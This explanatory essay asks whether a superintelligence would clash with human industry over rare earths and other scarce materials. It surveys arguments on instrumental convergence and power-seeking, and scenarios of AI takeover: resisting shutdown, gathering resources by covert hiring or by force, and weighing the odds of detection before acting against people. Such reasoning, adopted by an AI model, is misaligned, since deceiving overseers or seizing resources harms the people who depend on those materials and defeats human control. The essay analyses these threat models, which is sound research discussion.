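# Rare earths and other scarce materials as a possible source of conflict with a superintelligence

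## Why a superintelligence would need materials, and what makes a material scarce

Every AI system runs on machines that contain silicon, copper, aluminium and small amounts of less familiar elements. Cars, power lines, aircraft and weapons use the same elements, and for some of them, one country refines nearly the whole world supply. If an AI far more capable than people needed more of these materials, it would draw on a supply that human industry already uses, and the two could come into conflict. How likely that is depends partly on the AI's goals and on what it would do if somebody else needed the same metal. It also depends on the metal, because people call metals scarce for several different reasons.

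### Superintelligence and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a very similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No publicly known system meets it, though AI has quickly come closer in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (Euronews, 2026)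 reports that some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun to arrive. The proof is an achievement in only one field and involved a human expert, but superintelligence is a less remote idea than it was when most of the arguments below first appeared. Any such system would need a substrate, the physical material in which a computation runs. Today that material is silicon chips, especially accelerators, which are built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs).

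A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers intended, but it need not be hostile. Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeat an example in which people direct a very capable system to cure cancer, and it kidnaps human test subjects or spreads robotic laboratories, harming the living world, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. A well-aligned superintelligence would need metal too, but a misaligned one might take it if the owner declined to sell.

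### The argument that almost any goal calls for more resources

The best-known early illustration comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He speculated that a machine given the harmless goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build computers that could search for a proof faster.

Alpöge and Claude have since found the proof without hardware on the scale Minsky described, so that goal never required it. His reasoning holds up better than his example, because the length of a search can't be known when it starts, and more computers would shorten it whether it turns out to be long or short.

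The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), so an agent with more of these can pursue almost any goal better. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro chose a chess-playing robot as the mildest machine he could think of, and argued that without very careful design it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and "try to steal resources". More matter and energy would let the robot play more or better chess, and a goal defined only in terms of chess gives it no reason to consider whoever had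 the matter before.

In 2012, Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. His standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eventually turns as much matter as it can reach into paperclips. His 2014 book on superintelligence brought the argument to a wide readership.

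All of this was informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, built a small mathematical model of it. They divide the universe into *n* regions, each in some state sᵢ, and give the agent a utility function, a score for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goal, which adds up over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

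The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides the pool among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has sent there. The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. It could be indifferent to the region where people live. A *cheap lunch* is a plan within a single region that returns all the resources it uses and yields some new ones, much as a solar panel generates more energy than went into making it.

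Suppose the agent's plan leaves alone a region it is indifferent to, and it has enough idle resources to start a cheap lunch there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding the cheap lunch never lowers the agent's score, and raises it if the extra resources make some better action possible elsewhere. The proof is easy, as they say, and the result depends mainly on the assumptions. The model has only one agent and treats people as part of a region's state. It also predicts that the agent will trade with others for as long as trade brings in more than taking by force would, but it doesn't settle how many resources force would use up against a real industrial economy.

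Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds two cautions. First, the thesis covers most goals, not all, and engineers might deliberately build an AI that does not gather resources. Second, a step is convergent only if it works better than the alternatives. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco fails this test if a $400 ticket would also get the traveller there. Gathering matter and energy in general passes easily, since it is hard to think of a plan that does better without them, but a specific method, such as gathering them with pickaxes, may well fail.

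Cornering the world's supply of one metal is a narrow strategy in this sense. The argument gives a reason to expect that a superintelligence would seek matter, but not, on its own, that it would seek neodymium or gallium. Whether it sought those metals would depend on what its hardware contained and what other materials could do the same job.

### Rare earths, critical minerals and reserves

Rare earths are seventeen metals: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides (the row from lanthanum to lutetium, usually shown below the main periodic table). They are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, the US Geological Survey's yearly statistical survey, reports that deposits rich enough to mine are less common than for most other minerals. The metals are also hard to separate because they are so similar chemically. Mines produced about 390,000 tonnes in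 2025, measured as oxides, roughly six times the amount in 1994. Magnets are the leading use, and the strongest permanent magnets rely on neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, known as the magnet rare earths.

A critical mineral is a material that is economically important and whose supply is easily disrupted. Governments decide which materials qualify, and their lists change. The American list, which the USGS draws up under a 2020 law, grew from 50 entries in 2022 to 60 in November 2025. Being on the list is weak evidence that a material is rare. It includes every rare earth except promethium, which is radioactive and almost absent from nature, but also silicon and aluminium, two of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Politics also plays some part. The draft of the 2025 list dropped arsenic and tellurium, but the final version restored them and added four more materials,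 including uranium and the coal used to make steel, both of which presidential orders had put forward for consideration.

Reserves are the part of a known deposit that companies can extract profitably today. Resources, in the geological sense, are a larger amount, covering all known or inferred deposits that could be extracted now or later. (Some USGS estimates of resources also include undiscovered deposits.) Companies replenish reserves when it is profitable to do so. In 1970 the world had copper reserves of about 280 million tonnes. Since then mines have produced some 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 stood at 980 million. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore usually gives the wrong date for when a metal will run out.

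### Four senses of "scarce"

A metal may be scarce because the Earth's crust contains very little of it. Rhenium, which helps jet engine alloys stay strong at high temperatures, is among the rarest elements in the crust, and mines worldwide produced only about 81 tonnes in 2025. Producers recover it only as a by-product of processing other ores, mostly molybdenum ore, which itself comes largely from copper mines. A copper company has little reason to mine faster for the sake of the rhenium, so supply responds weakly to rhenium's price. The price nearly doubled during 2025 yet mine output hardly changed, although a year is a short time for any mine to respond.

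Other metals are plentiful overall but can be mined in only a few places. Steelmakers use niobium to strengthen steel, and the USGS considers world resources more than adequate for projected needs. Most of the known niobium is in carbonatite, an uncommon igneous rock, and Brazil produces about 93% of the world's supply.

Sometimes the ore is available but there are too few plants to turn it into usable metal. In 2025, American companies mined minerals containing dysprosium and the other heavy rare earths. Several refined small quantities, but none sustained production on a commercial scale, and the United States still imported all the heavy rare-earth compounds and metals it used. Analysts often measure this kind of dependence by refining concentration, the largest producing country's share of the world's refined output of a material.

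Finally, a metal can be scarce because the few suppliers who control it choose not to sell it. Gallium is used in specialised chips and lasers, and the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains far more of it than producers recover. But China produces 99% of primary gallium. In August 2023 it imposed export controls, which are government rules that ban exports of a good or require a licence for them. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then lifted the ban for one year in November 2025.

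These kinds of scarcity overlap a good deal. Gallium is also a by-product metal, and Brazil could use its position in niobium to exert power over buyers. But they call for different remedies. New refineries would relieve a shortage of dysprosium, and a change of policy in Beijing could ease a shortage of gallium within weeks. Less can be done about a shortage of rhenium, where the options are recycling, using less of it or finding a substitute. How much trouble a shortage gave a superintelligence would depend heavily on which kind it was.

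### What form a conflict could take

If a superintelligence needed more of a metal than sellers were offering at the going price, its simplest option would be to outbid other buyers. Its owners might have asked only for a larger data centre, and everyone involved could be acting legally. Other industries would still suffer, most of all when the metal is a by-product, because a higher price then brings out little new supply and each extra tonne for one buyer comes largely from another.

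A superintelligence could also press for new mines or changes in trade rules by lobbying officials or appealing to the public, as human interest groups constantly do. In March 2025 the American president ordered agencies to speed up mining permits, and that October the Democratic Republic of Congo replaced a ban on cobalt exports with a quota. An AI that argued better than any human lobbyist might get more of the changes it wanted, harming people who live near the mines or countries on the other side of a trade dispute.

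A superintelligence might instead obtain materials by deception. *If Anyone Builds It* sketches a scenario in which the AI hires people for small tasks that arouse no suspicion, none of them aware of the others, until it has supply chains and factories entirely under its own control. It might also take materials by force, seizing mines, refineries or stockpiles, or disabling whoever could defend them.

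An obedient AI could outbid rivals or lobby on a company's instructions, but deception and force, as meant here, require an AI that acts against its owners. If a government ordered its AI to help seize a foreign mine, that would be a conflict between people, with the AI as one side's new weapon. Solving the alignment problem would therefore remove the worst forms of conflict over materials but leave the milder ones.

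Writers on AI and on minerals support four views of how this might turn out. The first is that a misaligned superintelligence would take whatever materials served its goals, no matter who was using them. The second is that it would have to preserve human industry until it no longer depended on human miners, refiners and chipmakers. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour self-sufficient AI. The third is that there are enough materials for both people and a superintelligence, on Earth or beyond it. The fourth is that people will fight over these materials before any AI has reason to.

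## The view that a superintelligence would take the materials people use

On this view, a superintelligence would use a copper mine or a warehouse full of magnets if they were useful to it and clear them away if they were in its way, as a builder does with the trees on a building plot.

### Soares's argument

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Soares (2023) asks why an AI that did not care about people wouldn't just leave them alone. His argument has three premises, though he does not number them.

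1. The AI is indifferent to people, so harm to them does not count against a plan.
2. The AI has goals that it can achieve better with more resources.
3. The resources that people live on or use are worth more to the AI than it would cost to extract them.

If all three premises are true, the AI takes the resources, and people lose whatever depended on them. The conclusion follows because an agent that gains on balance and does not mind the damage has no reason to refrain. Any disagreement must be about whether the premises would be true of a real system.

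Soares gives energy as an example. He recalls, from a calculation he says he hasn't checked in years, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that falls on it as sunlight in a day. This energy is tiny by cosmic standards, but the AI could use it at the start, and an early boost might let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

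He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on using up the Earth. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first, and Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of those people than to police them forever. Though he doesn't mention it, the same reasoning would give an AI that wanted no rivals a motive to seize accelerators and chip factories, even if it had no use for them, so that nobody else could use them.

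He answers the objection that people haven't wiped out cows by pointing to horses. Their numbers collapsed once cars could do their work, and the remaining horses are kept because some people like having them around. Trade would protect people only as long as the AI could not turn the same matter into a better trading partner.

The claim with the least support is that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. The essay assumes this, as Soares says several times in the comments. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he thinks such an AI might replace people with a version altered to suit its tastes.

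### Why the asteroids do not settle the matter

Soares argues that a superintelligence could mine both the asteroids and the Earth, so the far greater amount of matter elsewhere in the solar system would not keep it from taking the materials people use. In his view, it would have reason to mine the Earth as long as the resources there were worth the effort of getting them.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares a superintelligence taking the materials people use to people clearing the forests chimpanzees live in. Hardly anybody wants chimpanzees gone. People already have plenty of land, but they also want timber and more land, and they can clear a forest without giving up the fields they have.

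The same page considers whether an AI might be content with a modest amount of resources. A person who wants both oxygen and a better world can easily get enough oxygen, but can always use more resources to improve the world. Likewise, an AI with thousands of goals could always use more resources if just one of those goals were open-ended. Even a goal as small as painting one car red could absorb more and more effort, because the AI could keep checking that the car was red and building defences against anyone who might repaint it. If a few solar systems' worth of matter were enough, the AI would still begin on Earth, with people at "ground zero".

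The reply about doing both is partly right, but early on an AI would have few machines and would have to choose where to use them, since an excavator in Chile cannot also mine an asteroid. Sites on Earth would come first because the machines are already there. Much later, machines would be plentiful and the Earth would be a very small part of what the AI could reach. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guesses in the comments on Soares's essay that killing people would then add only a billionth or a trillionth to the AI's resources. Yudkowsky, however, points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a billionaire does not give away $77 just because he can easily afford to.

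### What the argument implies for metals

Soares and Yudkowsky write mostly about energy and atoms in general. Metals such as gallium and neodymium are a somewhat different case, because the human body contains almost none of them. An AI short of these metals would gain nothing by taking people apart, but it would want things that people have dug up, purified and built.

The materials people use are valuable because of the work already done on them. Ordinary rock is less than a hundredth of one per cent copper, while the ore that companies mine is often around one per cent and a power cable's core is nearly pure. To make a bar of neodymium, somebody had to mine the ore, concentrate it and separate out the metal. A builder in a hurry would much rather have refined metal than start from rock, though it could use rock from anywhere if it had unlimited time.

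A superintelligence might well be in a hurry. According to the supplement's page on instrumental convergence, it would prefer faster plans, other things being equal, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. It might also face a deadline if people were close to building a rival. The quickest way for it to get supply chains and factories would be to take over existing ones.

Soares's premise about cost is more plausible for some forms of metal than for others. Refined metal in a warehouse is concentrated and ready for use, so it would be an obvious target, though an AI that was expanding quickly would soon use it up. A working smelter or separation plant is more valuable because it keeps producing, so the AI would redirect its output rather than dismantle it. Copper in a city's power lines is concentrated and easy to find, but stripping it would cut off electricity that the AI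 might be using. The magnets in old phones are an even worse source, since each contains very little metal and the phones are spread among billions of owners. Collecting them could easily take more effort than opening a mine.

For metals, the argument is mainly that a superintelligence would divert refined output, and much less that it would strip the planet bare. Diversion could still be disastrous, because people could not maintain power grids, farm machinery or hospitals for long without new copper, magnets and alloys.

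Refined stocks and working plants would be most useful to an AI early on, when it had few of its own, but it would then be least able to seize and defend them, and it might still need the people who run them. Once it had its own mines and refineries, seizing somebody else's would save it little time. The danger is greatest in between, when the AI is strong enough to seize these supplies and still needs them.

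That period would matter more if there were several AIs. Christiano argues in the same discussion that moving a few days faster hardly changes how much a whole society can obtain in the long run, but can give one side in a war a much larger share. He considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, ahead of the indifferent harvesting that Soares describes. Soares doubts that the fighting would last, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If Christiano is right, an AI might seize a refinery even if it had some regard for the people who relied on the plant, as human governments at war have often done.

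### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen argue that an AI's goals would make no difference in the long run. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to their theory, argues that evolutionary pressure would gradually push any AI that is self-sufficient, in Cotra's sense, to expand until the Earth was uninhabitable for living things.

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the reasoning in nine steps. A self-sufficient AI would consist of an enormous number of parts, including chips, robots, factories and pieces of code. It would constantly repair, replace and improve them, and it could not foresee every result. Some changes would happen to make a part more likely to last or be copied. These would build up whether or not the AI intended them, much as a cancer grows from the few cells that escape the immune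 system. Eventually most parts would help create conditions in which more parts like them could exist, and those conditions would be bad for people.

The argument about materials starts from the chemical differences between machines and human bodies. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, puts most reactions of silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000°C, and most reactions of carbon compounds between −100 and 500°C. It adds that silicon-based machinery needs "a larger alphabet of elemental materials". Yen concludes that people could survive only behind a barrier that never failed, and that only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it. The machines would have no economic reason to do so, because they could supply better labour and ideas than people could offer.

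Unlike Soares's argument, the theory does not require the AI to start out indifferent, so even an AI that its makers had aligned perfectly would become dangerous. It also suggests that machines would seek metals whatever their goals, because selection would favor machines that secured the materials they were made of.

The argument is weakest at the fifth of Petillo's steps, the claim that an AI would need more control over its own parts than any system could have. Petillo says that a proof is beyond the scope of the essay and offers an intuition instead. In a box of gas, small irregularities average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the orbiting bodies, an AI could not foresee the effects of its own changes.

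That would show that prediction is hard, but control often works without long predictions. In the comments on Petillo's essay, one reader objected that engineers use backups and safety margins so that small errors cancel out, and that a superintelligence should be better at this. A defender of the theory answered that a Boeing airliner lost a door panel in mid-air despite the extra scrutiny that had followed two fatal crashes. But regulators then grounded the model, inspectors checked the bolts, and the aircraft went back into service, whereas the theory requires failures that nobody ever manages to correct. Another reader asked for the proof and was told that people first had to understand the overall shape of the argument.

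Petillo treats it as uncontroversial that machines and living things need incompatible conditions, citing the heat and poisonous chemicals used to make silicon wafers. But chip factories already keep both indoors, often near where their workers live. A sympathetic critic, commenting on Ellen's *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, agrees that the physical needs of machines are evidence about their long-run tendencies, but doesn't think the outcome is logically necessary, since machines could also use the rest of the solar system. A reader of Yen's summary points out that if people have nothing to sell, they are safe only if the AI cares about them, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

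Machines can use a wider range of elements than living things do, and living things barely use many of the extra ones. No plant needs dysprosium, for example, so machines that spread by securing more of it would compete with carmakers and wind-turbine manufacturers long before they competed with forests. Yen does not draw this implication. Even if the theory is right, it describes a slow drift with no definite timescale, so it is little help in predicting whether an AI and human industry would clash over a shortage in the AI's first decade.

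### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written the most detailed criticism of the idea that AIs would seize power and resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
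- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and Thorstad argues that the usual arguments do not establish the last one. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. By the same reasoning, an AI could have a use for all the world's refined copper and still leave it with its owners.

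He accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would not threaten anyone's supply of copper. Soares's argument requires much more extreme misalignment, in which the AI has no concern for people or so little that its other aims outweigh it.

Soares does have an answer for the AI that cares a little, in the mathematical model he built with Benson-Tilsen. Suppose that the state of the region where people live can change the agent's score by at most *c*. Let U(π) be the score of the best plan that extracts nothing from that region, and U(π′) the score of the same plan with a "cheap lunch" added there, meaning a way of extracting resources that more than pays for itself. If

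U(π′) > U(π) + c

then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. A little concern for people, in other words, protects them only when there is little to gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this view with a universe made of bits. Destroying a good bit in one region releases a unit of energy, which the agent can use to restore a used-up bit in another. If the agent values each good bit at 1 where people live and at 2 elsewhere, it loses 1 and gains 2 each time it destroys a bit where people live to restore one elsewhere. It therefore continues until it runs out of bits to destroy or to restore.

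Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, responds that the designers would choose those values, and that the mathematics doesn't imply they would choose badly. If the values were reversed, the agent would send resources to the region where people live. He also suggests a simple safeguard, in which the AI could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by γ or γ². If γ were 0.01 for a plan to seize every magnet factory in the world, multiplying by γ² would divide the plan's value by 10,000.

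The safeguard is only as reliable as the estimate of γ, and a large enough gain would outweigh even a ten-thousandfold penalty. The point about designers is stronger, but it assumes they can set an AI's values as easily as a modeller sets a number. Developers shape today's systems through training and cannot directly specify how much weight an AI should give people.

Thorstad is optimistic because he thinks language models understand morality rather well. In the 2026 paper, he tells GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it is a superintelligence whose only aim is to cure cancer quickly. He asks whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answers that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is decent evidence that such models can identify what people would object to, but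 much weaker evidence of how a far more capable system would behave, since an AI that meant to do harm would have good reason to give the same answer.

Thorstad is more convincing about the best-known theorem in the field, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They prove that for most ways of assigning rewards to possible states of the world, an agent does best by keeping its options open. Since an agent that has been switched off has no options left, most such agents would avoid being switched off. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there. A clever agent would presumably see little difference between these states, so their number is a poor guide to what agents will do. Turner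 and colleagues offer only a conjecture for the step that matters here, from keeping options open to accumulating resources at the expense of others.

### What survives the criticism

The best reply to Thorstad is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney agrees that existing theorems rest on rather special assumptions, and starts again from a more general model. In this model, an agent has more power, roughly, if it can bring about a larger range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. Tarsney proves that when two options can be ranked by power in this sense, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the one that offers more.

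Two options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give an agent without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent might be offered one of two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first, which is certain to satisfy it, while the second would do so with probability 11/12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, because a chance of 1/4 is better than 1/9. Similarly, nobody could say whether an AI would prefer a warehouse full of gallium or a dependable contract with a gallium refiner without knowing something about its goals.

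If an agent had a chance to gain the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, however, almost any goal would give it a reason to seek that power, unless it expected to do very well anyway or the attempt would badly set back its goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a good guide to AIs with a real chance of near-absolute power, and a poor one to AIs in a world like today's, where even the strongest have to deal with others. An AI would thus have the most reason to seize materials if it were far ahead of everybody else. An AI with many equals would have more to lose by raiding a refinery and more reason to pay for what it needed.

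An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so willing to defer to one another that any of them could decide the toppings. But he finds it plausible that power is at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. The competition is clearer with metals, because a tonne of dysprosium used in an AI's robots cannot also be used in electric cars.

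None of this establishes that an AI would be indifferent to people. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. But he adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is the most serious problem for Thorstad's argument, which shows that nobody has proved an AI would take what people use, but not that it is unlikely to. An AI could make good use of a refinery whether it cared a great deal about people or not at all. Which kind developers end up with will depend on how hard alignment proves to be, which Tarsney thinks is still unclear.

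## The view that dependence on human industry would restrain a superintelligence

An AI that wanted a refinery would also need the people who keep it running, at least for some time. On this view, that need would restrain even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people, because wrecking human industry would cut off its own supply of electricity, spare parts and chips. Any such restraint would last only as long as AI needed human labour, and informed people's estimates of how long that will be differ by decades.

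### Heninger's argument

Yudkowsky once wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, replies in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that a war can have two losers. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

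If everyone died tomorrow, the hardware that AI runs on would not last long. People operate the power plants that supply data centres, and many parts of the grid break and need replacing. Heninger puts the working life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, which is spread around the world and has only a few important companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers pass it on by working alongside newcomers, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

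Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might work out how to do all of this itself. But it could not be confident without trying, and if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Good robot hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, because making a chip also takes skills that most people lack despite having good hands.

The AI could practise industrial work before it attacked, but Heninger thinks people would be more likely to notice, because it is much easier to tell whether a clever machine is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. It could also try to enslave or persuade the workers until it had learned their skills. It would then need the cooperation of everyone whose skills mattered, across many countries and many different views, which should be harder to get than the cooperation of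 a small group it had picked.

Finally, an AI might not mind dooming itself. Heninger answers that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals would have much less reason to gather resources or kill everyone. He admits that some people commit murder-suicide, and that an AI might too.

This last answer is a good one, because it uses the same premise as the argument for worrying. Anyone who expects an AI to seize resources for the sake of its distant goals should also expect it to look after the machines it runs on. But waiting has its own dangers for the AI. Suppose it could keep itself going without people with probability *p*, and that if it waits until it is ready, people will catch and stop it with probability *q*. If only the long run matters to it, it should wait as long as

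1 − q > p

If *p* is 5%, an AI would do better to wait even if it expected to be caught nine times out of ten. As robots spread, *p* rises. An AI that expected people to replace it next month might also gamble at odds that one that felt less threatened would refuse.

One LessWrong reader objected to Heninger's argument on the grounds that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would surely have secured its independence already. The reader is probably right, but concedes Heninger's main point that independence has to come first. Another reader suggested that the AI might partly escape its dependence by inventing a much simpler way of making its hardware, keeping a fraction of humanity at work, or inheriting enough automated industry to give it years to learn repairs. On the AI Impacts blog, a critic complained that Heninger never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overstates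 difficulties that have obvious partial remedies. The complaint is fair. Heninger shows that a sudden massacre would be reckless today, but does not estimate how long that will remain true.

### The silicon leash

The blogger dnhkng estimates in *The Silicon Leash* that a superintelligence would depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years, because more computing power requires new chips. The best chips come from a handful of factories, known as fabs, that cost $20 billion to $40 billion each and take three to five years to build. Those fabs rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, with the help of more than 5,000 suppliers. The suppliers depend on rare-earth mines and refineries, which in turn need a working economy and people willing to cooperate.

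An EUV machine is a good example of something that intelligence alone can't produce. It fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, making a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors polished to nearly atomic smoothness then direct the light. ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology.

Owning the machines isn't enough either. dnhkng points out that Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung use the same ASML equipment and have comparable research budgets, yet analysts' estimates for 2025 put TSMC's yield on 3-nanometre chips (the share that work) above 90% and Samsung's at about 50%. The difference lies in unwritten know-how, such as which tool runs slightly hot and how the morning shift compensates. An AI that took control by force would supposedly lose this know-how, because nobody can extract it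 from people who refuse to share it.

The essay's figure of 10 to 20 years does not follow from its other figures. EUV lithography took 17 years to invent, but copying an existing machine should be quicker when its designs are available and its makers are still alive. The longest of the other delays is 7 to 10 years, for a rare-earth processing plant, and an AI could work on several of these projects at once. The essay's example of neon also counts against it. Ukraine supplied roughly half of the neon used in chipmaking until the war closed its two main producers in March 2022, but the industry avoided a shortage by using stockpiles and recycling.

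The claim about force is doubtful too. Stalin's government made imprisoned engineers design aircraft, and some of the aircraft were very good. An AI may never need to force anyone. More than 600 of TSMC's American employees learned the work from willing teachers during 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan. If chipmakers bring AI into their factories to raise yields, they will teach it willingly too.

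The essay's more unusual argument is that AI could break the chain by accident, by putting its customers out of work. The model is

dAᵢ/dt = Vᵢ · (1 − Aᵢ) · log(1 + compute)

where Aᵢ is the share of the work in sector i that machines have taken over and Vᵢ is how readily that sector automates. The term in brackets slows the process as less work remains. Since anyone can copy software in an afternoon and nobody can copy a factory, dnhkng gives office work a much larger V than physical work, and supposes that by 2035 machines will do 70% of the former and 30% of the latter. Unemployed people then stop buying phones and cars, and spending on chips falls from $656 billion in 2024 to $334 billion, barely above the $300 billion that the industry is said to need.

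That total contains an error. Companies initially spend $350 billion to $400 billion and cut $150 billion, but the sum counts $150 billion as what they have left. With the correct remainder, the total is about $400 billion, well above the threshold. Still, a firm that sells specialised chemicals to chip factories may also depend on orders from carmakers and hospitals, and might close a product line if those orders stopped. An AI that needed chips would therefore have some interest in the prosperity of people outside the chip industry.

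### How soon AI could do without people

AI stops depending on human industry when it becomes self-sufficient. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes testing this by asking whether AIs could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks AIs might pass this test within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

The AIs would first have to keep existing infrastructure running, with many robots repairing power lines, cooling systems and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find new raw materials whenever the old ones ran short. Cotra counts only what has been built, so an AI that could run a power station, but that people had never allowed near one, might fail the test. She doubts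 that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years, because AI and chip companies are eager to automate and face little regulation.

In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the change into three stages, based on how an industry's output would change without people. Today nearly every industry would produce nothing, because machines such as combine harvesters still need people to run them. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could barely keep it going without people, *parity* when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity about two years after reaching adequacy. AI production, which includes the chip factories, their suppliers and the power plants, would reach these stages later.

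An AI would therefore become self-sufficient gradually. At adequacy, the point at which it could survive without people, it would still lose nearly all its output by killing them, including most of its supply of refined metal. That loss would shrink with each year of further automation. An AI with a rival could hardly accept such a loss at first, so the restraint might last some years after the AI became self-sufficient.

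Cotra expects AI to beat the best experts at any task done remotely by computer in the early 2030s, according to a summary of her interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. Within one or two years after that, she thinks AIs could be running chip factories, making repairs and gathering raw materials without human labour. Her forecast for computer tasks may prove too cautious. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that on 5 March she wrote that AI was already starting to meet the predictions she had made in January. Her estimate that physical work would follow within one or two years is much more open to dispute.

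### What divides Cotra and Lee

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate this question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes.

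Lee's doubts come from seeing working robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by the company Starship delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. Ten years ago, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Once somebody builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion of them.

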